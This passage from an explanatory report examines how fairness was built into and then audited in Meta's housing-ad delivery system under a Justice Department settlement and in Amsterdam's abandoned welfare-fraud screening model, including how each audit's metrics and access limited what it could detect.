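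But the benefit has gone mostly to researchers and officials. A job applicant is unlikely to search several parts of an employer's website for an audit, or to know that a ratio of 0.95 may come from random numbers.

Connecticut's legislators borrowed from New York's law but left out the audits. From October 2027, employers there must tell people the name and purpose of an automated hiring tool, what personal data it analyses and where the data came from, as Cunningham and Witt explain. The law doesn't require bias testing, though courts may take a company's own tests into account in discrimination cases. Applicants may therefore not learn how often the tool selects people from their group.

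## Two systems built to be fair and then checked: Meta's housing advertisements and Amsterdam's welfare screening

New York's law requires hiring tools to be tested whether or not anyone tried to make them fair. In two other cases, the developer built fairness in and others then measured the result. Under a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta changed how it delivers housing advertisements, and an outside reviewer verified that it met the agreed targets. Amsterdam corrected a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it.

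### What Meta agreed to

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's software then picks who sees it, partly by predicting who will respond. An ad aimed at everyone can therefore reach mostly men or mostly white people. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and in housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled immediately.

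Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had to withdraw a tool that helped housing advertisers find people similar to their existing customers. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which brings the audience that sees a housing ad closer to the audience the advertiser chose. The $115,054 penalty was the most the Fair Housing Act allowed, according to the department's page on the case. A trial was the bigger threat, because the department announced at the time that it would end the settlement and take Meta to court if it found the new system inadequate.

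Meta and the department agreed on targets in January 2023, a few days before the first test period began. But the settlement had required Meta to report to the department every month on the system's performance before proposing targets, so Meta knew roughly what the system could achieve when it agreed to them.

### How the system compares two audiences

The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of it that saw this particular ad. Meta compares the two by impressions, where one impression is one display of an ad to one person. For each group,

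eligible share = impressions of all ads seen by the group's eligible members in the past 30 days / the same total for everyone eligible

delivered share = impressions of this ad seen by the group / all impressions of this ad

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|.

Meta calculates the variance once for men and women and once for four ethnic categories: white, Black, Hispanic and everyone else. The variance is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the audience that saw the ad to match the eligible audience, which is different from variance in statistics. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience and women receive 60 percent of an ad's impressions, the variance is 10 percent.

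This measure can be more lenient than an impact ratio. Suppose the lender's 452 approvals were ad impressions. Group B makes up 40 percent of the applicants but received 152 approvals, or 33.6 percent of the total, so the variance is 6.4 percent. That is within the settlement's looser limit of 10 percent, although the impact ratio is 0.76. An ad that reached nobody in a group making up 8 percent of the eligible audience could also stay within that limit, since only 8 percent of its impressions would have to shift to match that audience.

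The eligible share also gives more weight to people who see more ads. If a housing ad's eligible audience is half women but women see 60 percent of all ads, the system's target for women is 60 percent of the housing ad's impressions.

### How it changes delivery

Whenever Meta has a space to fill, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. The winner is the ad with the highest total value:

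total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta bid for them. The VRS multiplies the bid to make an ad more or less likely to win. Suppose an ad bids $2 for a user with an action rate of 0.05 and has a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 0.12, and it loses to a rival ad whose total value is 0.13. If the VRS raises the bid by 20 percent, the total value becomes 0.14 and the ad wins.

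A machine learning model sets the direction of each adjustment based on the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user. Meta doesn't give the model the user's sex or ethnicity, but the summary must contain some information related to group membership, or the adjustments couldn't shift impressions from one group to another.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their ethnicity from surname and postcode using BISG. It places a user in an ethnic group if the estimated probability reaches 50 percent. It then adds random noise to the group totals to provide differential privacy. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta's own account of the system, explains that the noise helps prevent anyone from identifying individuals in the totals.

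### What the reviewer verified

The targets set the share of housing ads that must stay within a limit of 10 percent and the share that must stay within a stricter limit of 5 percent. The table combines the reviewer's first and fifth reports, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). It covers ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Variance limit | Target, January to April 2023 | Result | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
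|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated ethnicity, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated ethnicity, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the final targets were one to six percentage points higher, and Meta met those too. Even so, 16 percent of the ads in the table's last column had an ethnic variance above 10 percent.

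Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays. The Justice Department consented to the choice, so the court didn't have to select a reviewer. The firm received totals for each ad, recalculated the variances and got exactly the same results as Meta. This shows that Meta calculated the variances correctly from those totals. Guidehouse couldn't check the totals themselves because it had no data on individual users or impressions.

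To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented about 10,000 people with surnames and postcodes drawn from US census data, and both firms processed the same records. The share of invented ads within the 5 percent limit for ethnicity fell from 54 percent without noise to an average of 33 percent with Meta's noise, so the noise usually made Meta's results look worse. It also made the figures for single ads unreliable. Over 30 runs on identical data, one ad's variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent, although the share of all ads within the 5 percent limit stayed between 30 and 35 percent.

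The cut-off for assigning ethnicity mattered more. When Guidehouse raised it from 50 to 60 percent, without adding noise, the share of invented ads within the 10 percent limit fell from 96 to 60 percent. The firm accepted Meta's 50 percent because researchers and banks commonly use cut-offs in that range. The invented ads weren't modelled on Meta's real ones, so the drop might be smaller in practice. But a drop that large was reason to test the cut-off on real ads, where the final targets were for about 80 percent to be within the limit.

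By the fifth report, Guidehouse had also examined how Meta samples the eligible audience. Some samples were smaller than Meta had requested, and some impressions were left out because the user's sex or location was unknown. Guidehouse calculated the most these problems could have raised Meta's results, and Meta had beaten every target by more than that.

### What an outside test found

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* describes the first independent experiments on the system. Four researchers ran them as ordinary advertisers, without Meta's cooperation. They ran each ad twice for 24 hours on a budget of $20, once with the VRS and once without it, and switched the VRS on by labelling the ad as a housing ad. They advertised hair products, golf, education, insurance and finance instead of housing, because Meta can reject a real housing ad that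 lacks the label.

The researchers built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black women, white women, Black men and white men. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the ethnicity of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region, so for the tests of ethnicity the researchers took Black voters from some regions and white voters from others. With six ads, two attributes and three audiences for each, they had 36 pairs.

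The system did what the settlement required. The ethnic variance was above 10 percent in all 18 tests without it, and fell below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15 when it was on. The variance for sex was already below 5 percent for 15 of 18 ads without the system. The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares, so they substituted the average delivery of the VRS ads, which makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. Still, ads for very different products had similar audiences once the system was on, which would be unlikely if it had no effect.

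The tests also measured effects that the targets don't cover. With the VRS on, an ad reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12 percent more. Meta otherwise showed the hair product ad mostly to Black women. In four of six pairs for that ad, the system narrowed the gap by showing it less to both groups being compared.

These averages come from small, short campaigns in one state. Each pair used two different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain part of the difference in any one pair. The averages are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size for a large advertiser.

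### Why the targets missed it

Guidehouse couldn't have found the rise in cost, because Meta gave it no data on costs. The loss of reach results from counting impressions instead of people. In the researchers' example, a system shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women each receive 100 impressions, so if they make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero even though only one woman saw the ad.

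The targets also count every ad equally, however many people see it. The researchers looked at about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms and found that the 19 percent with the most impressions accounted for 79 percent of the 1.3 billion total. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81 percent target for ethnicity on ads with more than 1,000 impressions while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers don't show that Meta does this, but the reviewer could check by comparing the number of impressions for ads that met the limit and ads that didn't.

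They recommend counting people reached, setting separate targets for small and large ads, and barring the system from reducing the total number of impressions. A reviewer could also run test ads like theirs, which don't depend on Meta's totals.

The higher cost is avoidable. In another 36 comparisons, the researchers divided the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. This nearly always reached more people in every group than a single VRS campaign, at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers couldn't copy the method, because they don't know their audience's ethnicity and the settlement forbids Meta to offer housing advertisers such targeting. Meta could divide budgets for them using the estimates it already makes, but it would then be treating users differently by ethnicity more openly than the VRS does.

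Meta voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023, as Austin reports. The outside test suggests that the system had much less effect on these ads than on housing ads. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent without the VRS. The test covered one ad on three audiences, but Meta has published no target for job and credit ads that anyone could use to judge the extension.

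### Whether oversight ended in 2026

Court oversight was due to run through June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced that it ended then or that the court extended it. The department's public case page dates from January 2025 and lists five reviewer reports, the last covering the period to August 2024. Under the settlement's schedule, five more four-month periods should have ended before oversight was due to end. Austin promised that Meta would post the reports as they appeared, but Meta's page was last updated in December 2023.

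If the settlement expired on schedule, it no longer requires Meta to run the VRS or pay a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, although when the system launched, the department gave up its claims over the company's earlier conduct.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2021, Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city wanted to show that it could detect fraud without discriminating. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city assessed the model's effects on data protection and human rights and applied an ethical guide.

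The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from an applicant's characteristics, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 characteristics, none of them sensitive, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. In early tests it unfairly singled out migrants and men. The city reweighted the training data, then ran a pilot on live applications, in which the model unfairly singled out Dutch nationals and women instead. The Digital Speaker is a blog, but the Rainforest Journalism Fund's page about a newspaper investigation of the project also reports that the first tests showed bias, that the city revised the model and that the pilot showed bias against women.

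A correction can overshoot in this way because reweighting doesn't control the model's decisions directly and new applicants may differ from past ones. Chance can also reverse a small gap. Suppose a test covers 200 honest applicants from each of two groups, and the model wrongly flags 20 percent of one and 16 percent of the other. The margin of error on the four-point gap is about 7.5 points, so the next 400 applicants could easily show a gap in the other direction.

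A city also has trouble measuring who is wrongly flagged, because it learns whether an application is improper only by investigating it. To compare error rates properly, the city would have to investigate a random sample of the applicants the model didn't flag, even though nobody suspects them.

The city concluded from its pilot that the model was "still not fair and effective" and scrapped it, according to the account republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as the end date.

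Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later examined the model. In response to their public records request, the city gave them several versions of it and data on how it had assessed real applicants. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) appeared nearly two years after the model's end date, too late to protect anyone in the pilot. But with several versions, the reporters could study how the model had changed, which Meta's outside testers couldn't do.

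### How the two checks differ

| | Meta | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the measure | Meta and the Justice Department, in negotiations | The city |
| Who held the sensitive data | Meta, which knew users' stated sex and estimated their ethnicity | The city |
| Who tested | Guidehouse on Meta's totals, and researchers with their own ads | The city in a live pilot, and later journalists |
| What the test could not see | Guidehouse: individual users and costs. Researchers: the eligible shares and the bid adjustments | Whether applicants nobody investigated were honest |
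| Who could act on the result | Meta, or the department through the court | The city |

Guidehouse was more independent of Meta than Amsterdam's staff were of their own project, yet the city's test led to the more drastic decision. Guidehouse had the narrower task of verifying whether Meta met the settlement's targets. The settlement let it request any information necessary for this, and take a refusal to the department and eventually the court, but gave it no such right to information about whether the targets were any good. Amsterdam's officials could consider whether the project was worth continuing.

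Amsterdam's case does not show that self-assessment works better. The city gave up little by stopping, because it had found its model ineffective as well as unfair. The choice would be harder for a city whose model caught a lot of fraud but wrongly flagged more women, or for a company that earns money from an unfair system. Amsterdam is also a public body that had to answer a records request, while a lender might never have to explain why it dropped or kept such a model.

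Meta's settlement dealt with that problem by giving an outsider the power to act. If Meta missed its targets in one four-month period, it had to explain the likely cause and how it planned to fix it. After two failures in a row, the department could start a formal dispute and, after allowing at least 60 days for talks, ask the court for a remedy. A serious disparity could therefore last for most of a year before a judge considered it. The procedure would not begin at all if Meta met the targets but its ads reached fewer people.
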